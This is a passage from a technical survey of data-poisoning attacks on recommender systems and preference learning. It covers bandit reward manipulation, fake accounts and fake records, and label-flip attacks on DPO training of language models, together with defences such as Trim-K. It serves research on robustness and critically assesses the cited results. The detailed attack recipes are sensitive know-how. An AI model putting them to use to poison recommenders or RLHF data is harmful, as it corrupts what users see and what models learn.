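The attackers so far see each pick before they decide what to change. Xu, Kumar and Abernethy (2021), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, study one who must set the false rewards for all arms before the algorithm picks. Rewards stay between 0 and 1. The attack has three phases:

1. For $C_1$ rounds, every arm's reward is 0.
2. For $C_2$ rounds, the target's reward is 1 and every other arm's is 0.
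3. The attacker leaves.

The first phase makes all arms look equally bad, so the algorithm tries each of them often and collects many false zeros for the arms other than the target. If the attacker promoted the target immediately, the algorithm would have few records for those arms, and a few genuine rewards could restore their averages.

Xu and colleagues simulated 50,000 rounds with two arms, whose expected rewards were 0.9 and 0.8, and made the second arm the target. The attack on UCB and Thompson sampling took 34 rounds in its first phase and 66 in its second. After these 100 rounds, or 0.2% of the total, both algorithms almost always picked the target. The attack on epsilon-greedy took 300 rounds.

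These low numbers depend on the target having an average reward of 0.8. The UCB algorithm behind them uses the bonus $\sqrt{\log T/N}$, which falls to about 0.8 for both arms after 34 rounds. By then, a rival with an average of zero can no longer beat the target's genuine average. In general, this takes about $K\log T/\mu^2$ rounds. For 20 articles, a target with a 4% click-through rate and a million visits, the first phase alone would take about 173,000 rounds.

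The attacker also needs to know the arms' expected rewards, and needs to know the algorithm to choose the lengths of the phases. Xu and colleagues offer a version that estimates the target's expected reward during the attack. As they describe it, the attacker counts how often the algorithm picks the target, which requires some observation.

They note that the randomized algorithm Exp3 is robust in this setting, although Ma and Zhou could steer it because their attacker sees each pick first. They also show that a learner can keep its guarantee of low regret while showing the target every time. If the better arm's loss is $1-1/\sqrt{T}$ and the target's is 1, always picking the target gives a total regret of only $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000 over a million rounds.

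### When lowering the rivals also lowers the target

The contextual recommenders described earlier kept separate weights for each article. Many others represent each item by numerical features and use one set of weights for all items, so changing one item's rewards can also shift the estimates for the rest. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) show in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* that in such systems, some targets cannot be promoted if the total change to rewards must grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

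Their example has three items, each described by two numbers. In the following version, the true weights are $(0.01, 0.01)$, one hundredth of theirs, to give realistic click-through rates:

| Item | Description | True rate | With weights (−0.02, 0.01) | With weights (0, −0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (target) | (0, 1) | 1% | 1% | −1% |
| B | (1, 2) | 3% | 0% | −2% |
| C | (−1, 2) | 1% | 4% | −2% |

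The attacker wants the algorithm to learn weights that make A look best. Lowering the first weight reduces B's predicted rate but raises C's by the same amount. The descriptions of B and C average to (0, 2), which is twice A's description, so their average predicted rate is always twice A's. If A's predicted rate stays at 1%, at least one of the other two is 2% or more. A can only come first if all three predicted rates are negative, as in the last column.

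The attacker would therefore have to lower the target's own rewards by about the same amount in almost every round, so the total change would grow in proportion to $T$. In a click log, the attack is impossible however much feedback the attacker changes, because rewards can't be negative. The attacker doesn't have this problem without item C, since the weights $(-0.02, 0.01)$ leave A at 1% and lower B to 0%.

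Wang, Xu and Wang turn this reasoning into a general test. Let $\tilde x$ be the target's description, and split the true weights into a part $\theta_\parallel$ that points in the same direction as $\tilde x$ and a part perpendicular to it. Only $\theta_\parallel$ affects the target's reward, so the attacker keeps it and replaces the other part with some $\theta_\perp$. The test is to find the largest margin $\epsilon$ for which

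$$\tilde x^\top\theta_\parallel \ \ge\ \epsilon + x_a^\top(\theta_\parallel+\theta_\perp)\quad\text{for every rival } a,$$

subject to $\tilde x^\top\theta_\perp=0$ and $\|\theta_\parallel+\theta_\perp\|_2\le 1$. The last condition keeps the false rewards on a normal scale. The target is attackable exactly when the largest $\epsilon$ is positive. In the example with three items, it is −0.01.

If the margin is positive, the attacker gives each rival the reward that the false weights predict and leaves the target's reward unchanged. Any learner with sublinear regret then picks the rivals in only a sublinear number of rounds. If the margin is zero or negative, Wang, Xu and Wang prove that ordinary LinUCB resists every sublinear attack without any special defence. If such an attack succeeded, nearly all of LinUCB's records would be genuine rewards of the target, which would keep its estimate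 for the target close to the true value.

Ordinary bandits without descriptions always pass the test, because the attacker can lower each arm's rewards separately. An item whose description is the average of two others fails the test, because it can never look better than both.

A positive margin is not quite enough for click data. Suppose the shop sells only A, B and an item described by (3, 2). To bring B's rate below A's without changing A's, the first weight must fall below −0.01, which gives the third item a predicted rate below −1%. A click log can't record a negative rate, so the attack would need a different design.

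### What an attacker pays without knowing the weights

Wang, Xu and Wang also design an attack for an outsider who doesn't know the true weights. The attacker first feeds the algorithm false rewards that make the target look best, and observes the target's genuine rewards. The attacker then runs the test with the estimated value and, if the target passes, chooses the false weights for the rest of the attack. The total change to the rewards is of order $T^{3/4}$ against LinUCB and $T^{4/5}$ against Robust Phase Elimination, an algorithm designed to tolerate corruption. Without constants and logarithmic factors, these are about 32,000 and 63,000 at a million rounds.

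In the LinUCB version, the attacker also makes one very large edit at the start of the second stage, using a single false reward to correct all the target's earlier ones. If the first stage has 1,000 rounds and overstates the target's reward by 0.1 in each, the correction is about −100, which is not a valid value in a click log.

Wang, Xu and Wang ran simulations with 30 arms and ten numbers per description, redrawing each environment until the target passed the test. Their results therefore show that the attack works on attackable targets, but not how common such targets are.

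*Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023) finds a similar boundary for algorithms that pick several items at once. An attacker who deletes rewards for items outside the target combination succeeds if that combination would then earn more than any other. A ranked list in the cascade model meets this condition if all its items get some clicks, because any list with different items must include at least one that now earns nothing. The paper also constructs a case in which an attacker can succeed with little false feedback if they know the expected rewards in advance, but fails if they have to learn them during the attack.

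*When Can You Poison Rewards?* gives a test for learners whose actions affect later situations. When each episode has only one step, the test reduces to Wang, Xu and Wang's. It assumes that rewards are linear in the chosen description of the environment. For more complicated environments, the researchers first had to learn such a description, and they warn that a result for the learned description may not hold for the original environment.

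An attacker can therefore steer some bandit algorithms with little false feedback, but not all of them. Little is needed when the algorithm learns about each arm separately and rewards are unrestricted, or when rewards are clicks and the target gets enough of them. When items share weights, the amount needed depends on the target and on which other items are available.

An "unattackable" target can still take less false feedback to promote over a realistic period than an attackable one. In the example with three items, if the system accepted negative rewards, the attacker could use the weights in the table's last column. Each display of A would need an edit of 0.02, for a total of about 20,000 over a million rounds. This is less than the 32,000 suggested by $T^{3/4}$ for an attackable target. The linear total exceeds $T^{3/4}$ only after about 6 million rounds, again ignoring constants.

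## Adding fake records and fake accounts

An outsider can rarely edit other visitors' clicks, but anyone can visit the page or open an account. Zeng and colleagues study attackers who therefore add fake but valid records, as in click fraud or fake reviews, and leave the genuine ones unchanged.

An attacker who can only add records can do less than one who can edit them. Suppose a rival article has 60 clicks from 1,000 displays and the target has 30 from 1,000. An attacker who can edit the log can make their click rates equal by changing 30 of the rival's clicks to non-clicks. An attacker who can only add records needs 1,000 fake displays without clicks to lower the rival's rate to 3%.

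Raising the target's recorded click rate to 6% takes only 32 fake clicks, but the effect fades. After the page displays the target to another 10,000 genuine visitors, 3% of whom click, the recorded rate falls to 3.3%. Lowering a rival's recorded rate has a longer-lasting effect, because the page then seldom displays the rival and collects little genuine feedback to correct the rate.

### Burying the rivals

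In Zeng and colleagues' 2025 paper, the attacker only makes rival articles look worse. The learner treats each fake record like a real one, so the record changes its article's average and adds one to both the article's count and the round counter.

The attack on UCB rests on what they call the suppression lemma. Let $K$ be the target and $i$ a rival, let $\beta$ be the error limit from Jun and colleagues' attack, and let $\delta_0$ be a number that the attacker chooses. If at some round $t$

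$$\hat\mu_i(t)\ \le\ \ell(t) = \hat\mu_K(t)-2\beta(N_K(t))-3\sigma\delta_0,$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, UCB does not pick the rival again before round $\exp(N_i\delta_0^2)$, where $N_i$ is the rival's number of records.

While nobody sees the rival, its average stays the same and only its bonus, $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N_i}$, can grow. The bonus doesn't reach $3\sigma\delta_0$ until that round. The term $2\beta$ again allows for lucky early rewards. With $\delta_0=0.2$, a rival with 346 records goes unseen for a million rounds, and one with 692 records for about a trillion.

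In the one-time version of the attack, the attacker waits until a rival has $\log T/\delta_0^2$ records and then adds

$$n_i=\frac{\hat\mu_i-\ell}{\ell-r_{\min}}\,N_i$$

records with the lowest possible reward, $r_{\min}$. This is just enough to pull the rival's average down to $\ell$. If the rival's average is 60% and $\ell$ is 20%, the attacker adds two fake non-clicks for each existing record, or 692 in all. A long run of non-clicks might look suspicious, so the attacker can mix in some fake clicks. If one fake record in ten is a click, the number needed doubles to 1,384.

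A site might also notice hundreds of fake records arriving together. Zeng and colleagues therefore describe a periodic attack that adds at most $f$ records per rival at a time and then pauses. They calculate a pause short enough that UCB should not return to the rival before the next batch.

The formula can return a long pause even when no pause is safe, because it squares the difference between the target's cautious estimate and the rival's average, and so ignores which is larger. The tests use batches of ten, and ten non-clicks lower a 60% average over 346 records only to 58.3%. If the target's average is lower than that, the rival is still ahead and no pause is safe.

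### What the experiments found

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on UCB with ten films from a MovieLens data set of binary ratings. The target was the least popular film, $\sigma$ was 1/2 and $\delta_0$ was 0.2. After a million records, genuine and fake together, both versions had made UCB pick the target in 99.68% of rounds. Nine rivals with 346 records each account for 0.31% of a million, nearly all of the remainder. UCB never picked a rival after that rival's first fake records arrived, so the batches of ten worked in practice despite the problem with the formula.

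As a comparison, they added the same fake records at random times, and UCB picked the target in only 0.02% of rounds. This is probably because most of the fake records arrived after the popular films had collected many thousands of genuine ratings, when a few hundred non-clicks could no longer lower their averages much. The attacker therefore has to watch the learner closely enough to act while each rival film still has few ratings.

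Against Thompson sampling, the attack reached 99.99% with an average of 17.65 fake records in a million rounds. This figure does not apply to clicks. The rewards in that test followed bell curves, with an average of 0.45 for the target and between 0.5 and 0.9 for the nine rivals. The attacker waited until a rival had 14 records and then added about two fake ones. Two zeros would lower an average of 0.9 only to 0.79, still well above the target's. The attack's formula requires each rival's average to fall below about −1.8, so the fake rewards must have averaged −19 or lower, and a site that records clicks or stars would reject such values.

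### The margin that clicks cannot supply

The attack works only if $\ell$ is above the lowest possible reward. Otherwise no number of valid fake records can pull a rival's average down to $\ell$. Zeng and colleagues' main theorem guarantees this with the assumption

$$r_{\min}\ \le\ \mu_K-3\beta(1)-3\sigma\delta_0,$$

where $\mu_K$ is the target's expected reward. On a page with 20 articles, with $\sigma=1/2$ and $\delta=0.05$, $\beta(1)$ is about 1.9. The target's expected reward would have to be at least 5.7 above the lowest reward, but a click is only 1 above a non-click. Star ratings don't help, because $\sigma$ increases with the width of the scale and the required margin increases with it.

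They mention a relaxed form that needs to hold only in the round when the attacker adds the records:

$$r_{\min}\ <\ \hat\mu_K(t)-2\beta(N_K(t))-\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is any fixed positive number. Here the error limit depends on how often the page has displayed the target, so it shrinks as genuine data accumulate. For an article that 3% of visitors click, $2\beta$ falls below 0.03 only after about 65,000 genuine displays, even if $\eta$ is almost zero. If a page with 20 articles picked them at random, that would take about 1.3 million visits.

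The attack on UCB also needs a margin of $3\sigma\delta_0$. If the attacker reserves half of the 3% for it, $\delta_0$ is 0.01, and the target needs about 287,000 displays. Each of the 19 rivals would also need about 138,000 records before the attacker could act on that rival, a total of 2.6 million. No other choice of $\delta_0$ makes the attack fit within a million visits. In the MovieLens test, $3\sigma\delta_0$ was 0.3, so the least popular film must have had positive ratings from more than 30% of its raters. The result is therefore weak evidence about a news article with a 3% click-through rate.

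The proofs also rest on the assumption that genuine feedback on an article arrives only when the algorithm picks it. But a review site that accepts fake reviews of restaurants it never recommended to the reviewer also accepts genuine reviews from people who found those restaurants on their own, and these dilute the fake ones. Zeng and colleagues note that if such feedback arrives at a steady rate, the number of fake records may have to grow in proportion to $T$.

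Steady random exploration also increases the number of fake records an attacker needs. The attack extends to any algorithm that rarely picks an article whose average remains below the leader's, but the fake records must then outweigh expected future displays as well as past ones. With 20 articles and the 33% exploration rate used at MSN, each rival gets about 16,500 random displays in a million visits. Halving the recorded click-through rate of all 19 rivals would take about 313,000 fake non-clicks, without any margin for error.

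### Adding records before launch

Operators often warm-start a new recommender by training it on a log of earlier interactions before it serves its first visitor. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng and colleagues study an attacker who adds valid records to this log but does not interfere after launch, so all later feedback is genuine. The attacker can read the genuine log and knows the algorithm and the horizon.

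They count an attack as successful only if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, UCB picks the target in every round after launch. Under Jun and colleagues' weaker definition, an attack still succeeds if UCB picks other items in a sublinear number of rounds.

For a target that nobody clicks, the required number of fake records follows from a short calculation. The attacker chooses a level $\rho$ and keeps the target's average above it and every rival's UCB essentially below it. Holding the target's average at $\rho$ over $T$ displays takes about $T\rho$ fake clicks. A rival with nothing but non-clicks has an average of zero, but its bonus must also stay below $\rho$, which takes $9\sigma^2\log T/\rho^2$ records. With $K-1$ rivals, the total is about

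$$T\rho+\frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\log T}{\rho^2}.$$

Increasing $\rho$ by 1% makes the fake clicks on the target 1% more expensive and the fake non-clicks on the rivals 2% cheaper. The total is therefore smallest when the attacker spends twice as much on the target as on all the rivals together. At that point it equals

$$\Lambda_T = 3\left(\frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\,T^2\log T}{4}\right)^{1/3},$$

which is of order $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$. For rewards on another scale, the 4 becomes $4R^2$, where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards.

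Zeng and colleagues prove that, when $T$ is large and the target's reward is close enough to the lowest, no attack that meets the strict criterion can use noticeably fewer records. They also prove that any attack with this few records must use about two thirds of them on the target.

For 20 articles and $\sigma=1/2$, the formula gives:

| | $T$ = 1 million | $T$ = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Level $\rho$ | 0.106 | 0.025 |
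| Fake clicks on the target | 106,000 | 2.5 million |
| Fake non-clicks on each rival | 2,800 | 66,000 |
| All fake records | 159,000 | 3.8 million |
| Share of all records | 16% | 3.8% |

The number of fake records grows sublinearly with $T$, since 100 times as many rounds need only 24 times as many fake records. But at a million rounds they make up 16% of the total, which is not a small share. Because $T$ includes the fake records, the recommender in the first column serves only about 841,000 visitors, and the attacker adds roughly one fake record for every five of them.

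The share of fake records is far higher on launch day. The theorem assumes that the genuine log is small, and the main tests use five genuine records per article. With 20 articles, that makes 100 genuine records beside 159,000 fake ones, so an operator who checked the log before launch would find that about 99.9% of it was fake. A longer genuine log would make the fake records less conspicuous, but Zeng and colleagues do not know how it would change the amount of false feedback the attack needs. It would make the averages harder to move but would also shrink the bonuses that the attacker has to overcome.

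### Why promoting the target now pays

Attacks that edit rewards in transit don't change the target's rewards, because the attacker would have to raise them in nearly every round. Two limits change this reasoning for an attacker who adds fake clicks before launch.

Because rewards must be valid, the rivals' averages cannot fall below zero. If nobody clicks the target, its average is zero too, so once the rivals' averages reach zero, only the bonuses differ. Each rival would then need about as many records as the target will ever collect, or about a million on a page with a million visits. Promotion raises the target's average above zero, so far fewer non-clicks are enough to rank each rival below the target.

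The attacker also can't return to add more fake feedback, so the fake clicks have to keep the target's average up to the end while genuine visitors keep ignoring it. Promoting the target therefore takes up most of the budget. However, a fake click on the target improves its position against all 19 rivals, while a fake non-click affects only one of them.

Zeng and colleagues point out that real manipulators often promote their own products. They cite Sherry He and colleagues, who observed Amazon sellers recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups and refunding their purchases in exchange for five-star reviews. The theorem is consistent with this behaviour, although sellers may simply find it easier to pay for praise of one product than for complaints about dozens of others.

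If genuine visitors like the target well enough, the attacker doesn't need to promote it. The number of fake records needed is then of order $K\log T$, the same order as in the 2025 paper. For a target that half of all visitors like, the attacker must add about 124 fake records for each of 19 rivals over a million rounds, or about 2,400 in total, which is 0.24% of all records.

However, the attacker must infer this popularity from the genuine log. The construction uses the target's average minus $2\beta$ as a safe lower estimate. With only five genuine records per article, $2\beta$ is almost 2, so this estimate is zero for every article, however popular. An attacker who wants the guarantee must then use the larger amount of false feedback.

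A 3% article lies between these cases. Over a million rounds, its genuine clicks supply part of the required level of 0.106, so an attacker who knew its true click-through rate could leave out about 30,000 of the 159,000 fake records. Over 100 million rounds, the required level is only 0.025, so the genuine clicks are enough. The attacker could skip promotion and bury the rivals with about 875,000 fake records, or 0.9% of the total. The figure of 3.8 million therefore applies to a target with almost no clicks or an unknown click-through rate, and is not a proven minimum for every unpopular article.

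### Tests of the warm-start attack

In these tests, each film from MovieLens-25M is an arm, and a rating of four stars or more counts as a click. The target is *Glitter*, for which 11 of 669 ratings (1.6%) count as clicks. The other arms are the most frequently rated films. In every run with ten films and up to a million rounds, UCB picked *Glitter* in every round after launch. Zeng and colleagues report that the number of fake records approached $\Lambda_T$ as $T$ grew. For ten arms and a million rounds, $\Lambda_T$ is about 124,000, or 12% of all records.

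They compare this with an attacker who stays after launch and sets every reward for a rival to zero. UCB still picked rivals in nearly half of the million rounds, because the target's average reward of 1.6% was barely above the rivals' zero. The comparison counts all of those rounds as false feedback, including rounds in which the visitor had not liked the film.

In their construction, the best allocation for Thompson sampling also gives two thirds to the target, while the best for epsilon-greedy gives it half. More records shrink UCB's bonuses, but they don't change how often epsilon-greedy explores at random. It shows each rival at random a predictable number of times, and the attacker needs enough non-clicks to outweigh the clicks from those displays even if every visitor clicks.

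If epsilon-greedy's exploration shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, the number of fake records is of order $\sqrt{TK\log T}$. With 20 articles, a million rounds and exploration probability $20/t$, the formula gives about 44,000 fake records, compared with 159,000 for UCB. With unlimited edits, UCB is the one that takes less false feedback to control. The difference is partly because the epsilon-greedy attack allows up to about 500 random displays of rival articles, while the UCB attack allows none. The guarantee for epsilon-greedy also assumes that the attacker wrote the entire log.

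### Fake accounts in recommenders trained in bulk

Many recommenders train on a large table of users and items instead of experimenting on their visitors, and the operator retrains them from time to time. Outsiders attack such systems by shilling, which means using fake accounts with misleading histories. Researchers usually state the attack's budget as the number of fake accounts divided by the number of genuine users.

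*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that attacks have typically needed fake accounts equal to more than 1% of a platform's users, and reports a noticeable effect with 0.05%. On a platform with a million users, 1% is 10,000 accounts and 0.05% is 500.

Their attacker promotes the target through a second item, the trigger, which is easier to recommend to the intended audience. The attack has four steps:

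1. The attacker trains a substitute recommender on public or partial data from the same platform.
2. For each candidate trigger, the attacker makes one small adjustment to promote it and measures how much this helps. The candidate with the largest improvement becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker creates fake accounts whose histories contain both the trigger and the target, so that the recommender learns to associate them.
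4. The attacker repeatedly retrains the substitute and adjusts the rest of the fake histories to promote both items.

The attacker doesn't need to know which model the platform uses. Searching all 20,679 books in one data set for the best trigger took about 3.4 hours, but searching only the 500 most popular took eight minutes and kept 95.5% of the effect.

Mao and colleagues measure exposure as the share of targeted users whose top 20 recommendations include the target. In their test on Amazon book data, a budget of 0.05% means five fake accounts, because they calculate it from the half of the 21,965 users that the attacker can see. When the recommender trains on everyone, five accounts are about 0.02% of the users. If each fake account had as many interactions as the average reader, about eight, the attacker would add about 40 records to the existing 172,066.

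With a matrix factorization recommender and an audience of readers with similar tastes, exposure rose from 0 to 0.38% with five accounts and to 1.14% with ten. All the exposure figures for this audience are multiples of 1/1,050, so the test group probably had 1,050 readers. In that case, the book reached four readers when the attack used five accounts and 12 when it used ten.

For a random third of the users, about 7,300 people, five accounts raised exposure to only 0.012%, or fewer than one reader on average. Ten accounts raised it to 0.40%, or about 29 readers.

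These small numbers are also unstable. Mao and colleagues later tested how easily a defender could find the fake accounts, again using the book data, the same type of recommender, five accounts and randomly chosen readers. Exposure was 0.19%, about 16 times as high as before. Exposure from the older attack they use for comparison rose from 0 to 0.15%, which left IndirectAD only slightly ahead.

On MovieLens-1M, a budget of 0.05% is a single fake account, and the matrix factorization result is not evidence that this account had an effect. Exposure rose from 5.82% to 6.20%, but two measurements without an attack, 5.36% and 5.82%, differed by more.

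The effect of larger budgets is easier to measure. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fixes the share of fake accounts at 1% and gives each one as many interactions as the average genuine user, so the fake accounts also supply about 1% of all interactions. On MovieLens-1M, the attack uses 60 accounts with 38 interactions each, adding about 2,300 interactions to the existing 226,310. On Gowalla, a log of places that people visited, it uses 131 accounts with 33 interactions each, adding about 4,300 to 433,356.

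Attackers usually design fake histories for a substitute model and hope they also work on the real one. Xie and colleagues found that much of the effect disappears when the two models differ. Their method slightly changes the substitute's parameters in the direction that hurts the attack most, and designs fake histories that work despite the change. For one existing attack on LightGCN, a recommender that learns from the network of links between users and items, the method raised exposure on MovieLens from 4.9% to 6.4%, compared with 4.2% without an attack. Xie and colleagues count a user as exposed if any of five target items appears in the top 20, so their percentages are not directly comparable with Mao and colleagues'.

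A share of all users also hides how much the attack changes the target's own record. The following table compares the number of fake accounts with the average number of genuine interactions per item, calculated from the published sizes of the data sets. The exposure figures for Xie and colleagues are the best results against LightGCN, and those for Mao and colleagues are for readers with similar tastes:

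| Test | Fake accounts | Stated share of users | Genuine interactions per item | Exposure before | Exposure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues, books | 5 | 0.05% | 8 | 0% | 0.38% |
| Mao and colleagues, books | 10 | 0.1% | 8 | 0% | 1.14% |
| Xie and colleagues, MovieLens | 60 | 1% | 70 | 4.17% | 6.63% |
| Xie and colleagues, Gowalla | 131 | 1% | 31 | 0.99% | 2.14% |

If every fake account interacts with the target, an average film on MovieLens gains 60 interactions on top of its existing 70. An average place on Gowalla gains 131 on top of 31, so four fifths of its record is false. The book that Mao and colleagues promote is more popular than average, so its record changes less than the table suggests, but a budget of 0.05% of users is still a much larger share of that book's readers.

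In each of Xie and colleagues' two tests, the attack causes about 150 more users to see at least one of the five targets. That is about 2.5 additional users per fake account on MovieLens and just over one on Gowalla.

An attacker also needs more than a sufficient number of accounts. Xie and colleagues tested fake accounts that interacted with the target items and with other items picked at random. With the same 1% budget, the target items' exposure under LightGCN on MovieLens was 4.16%, compared with 4.17% without an attack. The better results came from attackers who had the genuine users' interaction histories and could design the fake ones around them.

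## Flipped preference labels

Some systems learn from choices between two options instead of clicks or ratings. A news page might show two headlines side by side and record which one the reader opens. Chatbot developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Each record is a label, "A preferred" or "B preferred", so an attacker can falsify it only by flipping it.

### From scores to preferences

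Researchers usually assume that each option $a$ has a hidden score $r(x,a)$ in context $x$. A link function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer the first option:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big).$$

The usual choice is the sigmoid, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. Options with equal scores each win half the time. An option that scores 1 higher than the other wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 2 higher wins 88%.

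A dueling bandit picks two arms in each round and learns only which one the visitor preferred. Its regret counts the shortfall of both:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[2r(x_t,a_t^*)-r(x_t,a_t)-r(x_t,b_t)\big].$$

A page could only avoid regret completely by showing the best headline against itself, which would teach it nothing.

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies an attacker who sees the chosen pair and the visitor's true preference before deciding whether to flip the label, and who can flip it in at most $C$ rounds. If 1 stands for "A preferred" and 0 for "B preferred", each flip changes the label by exactly 1. The number of corrupted rounds therefore equals the sum of the absolute changes, as it does for flipped clicks.

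But an attacker can do more with preferences than with clicks. When a user ignores a displayed item, there is no click to delete, but the attacker can reverse every preference for a rival. Each flip also takes a win from one option and gives it to the other, so if readers prefer A to B in 550 of 1,000 comparisons, 51 flips put B ahead by 501 to 499.

### A learner that plans for a number of flips

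In Di and colleagues' model, the score is a linear function of $d$ numbers that describe the visitor and the option together. The learner looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. A false label does the most damage in an unusual comparison, because few other records contradict it. The algorithm therefore gives comparison $i$ the weight

$$w_i=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\alpha}{\|\phi_i\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}}}\right\}.$$

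Here $\phi_i$ is the difference between the two options' descriptions, and the denominator measures how uncertain the learner is about this comparison, much like the bonus in LinUCB. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a comparison with uncertainty 0.05 counts in full, but one with uncertainty 0.5 counts a fifth as much.

The weight times the uncertainty never exceeds $\alpha$, so $C$ flips add at most $\alpha C$ to the learner's error limit. Di and colleagues set $\alpha=\sqrt{d}/(C\sqrt{\kappa})$, which keeps this maximum the same for any $C$. Here $\kappa$ is a lower limit on the slope of the link function. Where the slope is small, one option wins nearly every time, so the choices give little information about the size of its lead. Planning for more flips makes $\alpha$ smaller, so the learner discounts more genuine comparisons too.

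With high probability, the regret is at most of order

$$\frac{d\sqrt{T}}{\kappa}+\frac{dC}{\kappa},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Di and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm there is some dueling bandit problem on which the regret is at least of order $(d\sqrt{T}+dC)/\kappa$, if $T$ is large enough. In the worst case, therefore, no algorithm can do substantially better.

Each flip raises the bound by at most about $d/\kappa$. The bound's two terms are equal when $C=\sqrt{T}$. Over a million rounds, 100 flips raise the bound by 10%, and 1,000 flips, or 0.1% of the labels, double it. 10,000 flips, or 1%, make it 11 times as large.

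The loss in absolute terms depends heavily on the range of the scores. If they lie between $-B$ and $B$ and the link function is the sigmoid, $1/\kappa$ is $2+e^{2B}+e^{-2B}$. With six numbers per description, a million rounds, and all constants and logarithms left out:

| | $B=1$ | $B=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible win rate | 88% | 99.8% |
| Bound without flips | 57,000 | 2.4 million |
| Addition to the bound per flip | 57 | 2,400 |
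| Largest regret possible | 4 million | 12 million |
| Flips that raise the bound to that maximum | 69,000 (6.9%) | 3,900 (0.4%) |

Di and colleagues reduce the first term with a second algorithm designed for the sigmoid. For $B=1$, the term falls from 57,000 to about 6,000. Each flip still adds 57, because the attacker can wait for comparisons where the slope is smallest, so about 105 flips now add as much as the first term.

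The designer must choose in advance how many flips to plan for. If the attacker flips more labels than that, the theorem no longer rules out regret that grows in proportion to $T$.

### Choosing which labels to flip in language model training

Developers also use preference labels to train language models, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the offline version, they collect all the labels before training. The learner doesn't choose what to compare, so it isn't a bandit, and the attacker is in the same position as one who rewrites a stored click log.

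In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) attack direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. They study a simplified model in which a vector $\psi$ describes each prompt-answer pair, and the probability of an answer is proportional to $\exp(\psi^\top\theta)$. Training adjusts only the parameters $\theta$.

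The attacker wants training to end at particular parameters $\theta^\dagger$. Training stops where the gradient of the loss is zero, so the attacker first calculates the gradient $g^\dagger$ that the genuine labels produce at $\theta^\dagger$, and then looks for flips that cancel it. Flipping label $i$ changes the gradient by

$$v_i=o_i\,\beta\,\big(\psi(s_i,a_i)-\psi(s_i,a_i')\big),$$

where $s_i$ is the prompt, $a_i$ and $a_i'$ are the two answers, $o_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which one the person preferred, and $\beta$ is a setting of DPO. The change doesn't depend on $\theta$. Before the flip, the comparison contributes $-\sigma(-z)v_i$ to the gradient, where $z$ depends on $\theta$. Afterwards it contributes $\sigma(z)v_i$. Because $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, the difference is always $v_i$.

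The attacker therefore needs the smallest set of labels whose vectors $v_i$ add up to $-g^\dagger$. Finding this set is computationally hard in general, and Yang and colleagues offer two approximate methods. The first searches for the nearest point in a lattice (a regular grid of points), with a penalty for using many flips, and becomes slow for large sets. The second is a greedy method that repeatedly picks the label whose vector is most closely aligned with what remains of the target, and subtracts that vector. It ignores whether the vector points towards the target or directly away from it, so some choices can make the result worse.

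If every description has length at most 1, the attacker needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|_2/(2\beta)$ flips. Yang and colleagues contrast flipping with adding false comparisons, where earlier theory found that the number an attacker must add is proportional to the size of the dataset. But their lower bound suggests that the number of flips grows similarly. The gradient $g^\dagger$ is a sum over all comparisons, so for a fixed target that differs from what a model would learn from the genuine data, doubling the data roughly doubles the gradient.

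### How many flips the attack needed

Yang and colleagues ran their experiments on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a public collection of choices between responses. They turned each response into 768 numbers with DistilBERT, a small language model whose parameters they kept fixed, and trained the simplified DPO model on 20,000 comparisons. They then tested the attacks on small subsets, flipping 7 of 50 labels (14%) and 10 of 401 (2.5%).

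These numbers don't show how many flips a harmful change would need, because Yang and colleagues picked 7 or 10 labels at random and defined the target as the result of flipping them. They then tested whether the attack could identify those labels. In a direct comparison on 50 labels, both methods found all seven. The lattice method took 0.69 seconds and the greedy method took 0.00014 seconds. On 401 labels, the greedy method did better when the researchers chose comparisons whose vectors pointed in different directions.

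Retraining on the seven flips moved the model's answer probabilities by a total of 0.224. The distance between models trained on the recovered flips and on the planted ones was only about 0.012. Yang and colleagues interpret this small distance as success in reaching the target, but the lattice test weakens that conclusion, because the distance hardly changed when a badly chosen penalty made the method miss most of the planted labels. Different sets of flips evidently produced similar models, so a small distance doesn't show that the attacker found the planted labels.

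None of these tests trained a model that generates text. In a neural network, the effect of a flip usually changes as the parameters change. The attacker can still choose flips that make the gradient zero at the target, but training may end somewhere else.

### A defence that discards the most influential comparisons

The same researchers use the constant shift for defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). Flipping a label reverses the direction of $v_i$ without changing its length, so a defender who doesn't know which labels are false can still calculate how much damage each flip could do. The paper's Trim-K method removes the $K$ comparisons with the longest vectors before training, where $K$ is the largest number of flips the defender expects. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

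Let $N$ be the number of comparisons and $s_{(j)}$ the $j$-th longest vector's length. For any attack with at most $K$ flips, the gradient under Trim-K differs from the gradient on all the genuine data by no more than

$$\frac{K s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}.$$

The first fraction covers the loss of genuine data, and the second covers flips among the comparisons that remain. The same reasoning gives ordinary DPO with no defence a limit of $\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}/N$, which is never larger than the limit with trimming, so this formula doesn't show that trimming helps. A sharper version of the theorem measures the loss of genuine data directly and may give a better result, but Yang and colleagues say their guarantees don't rank the methods.

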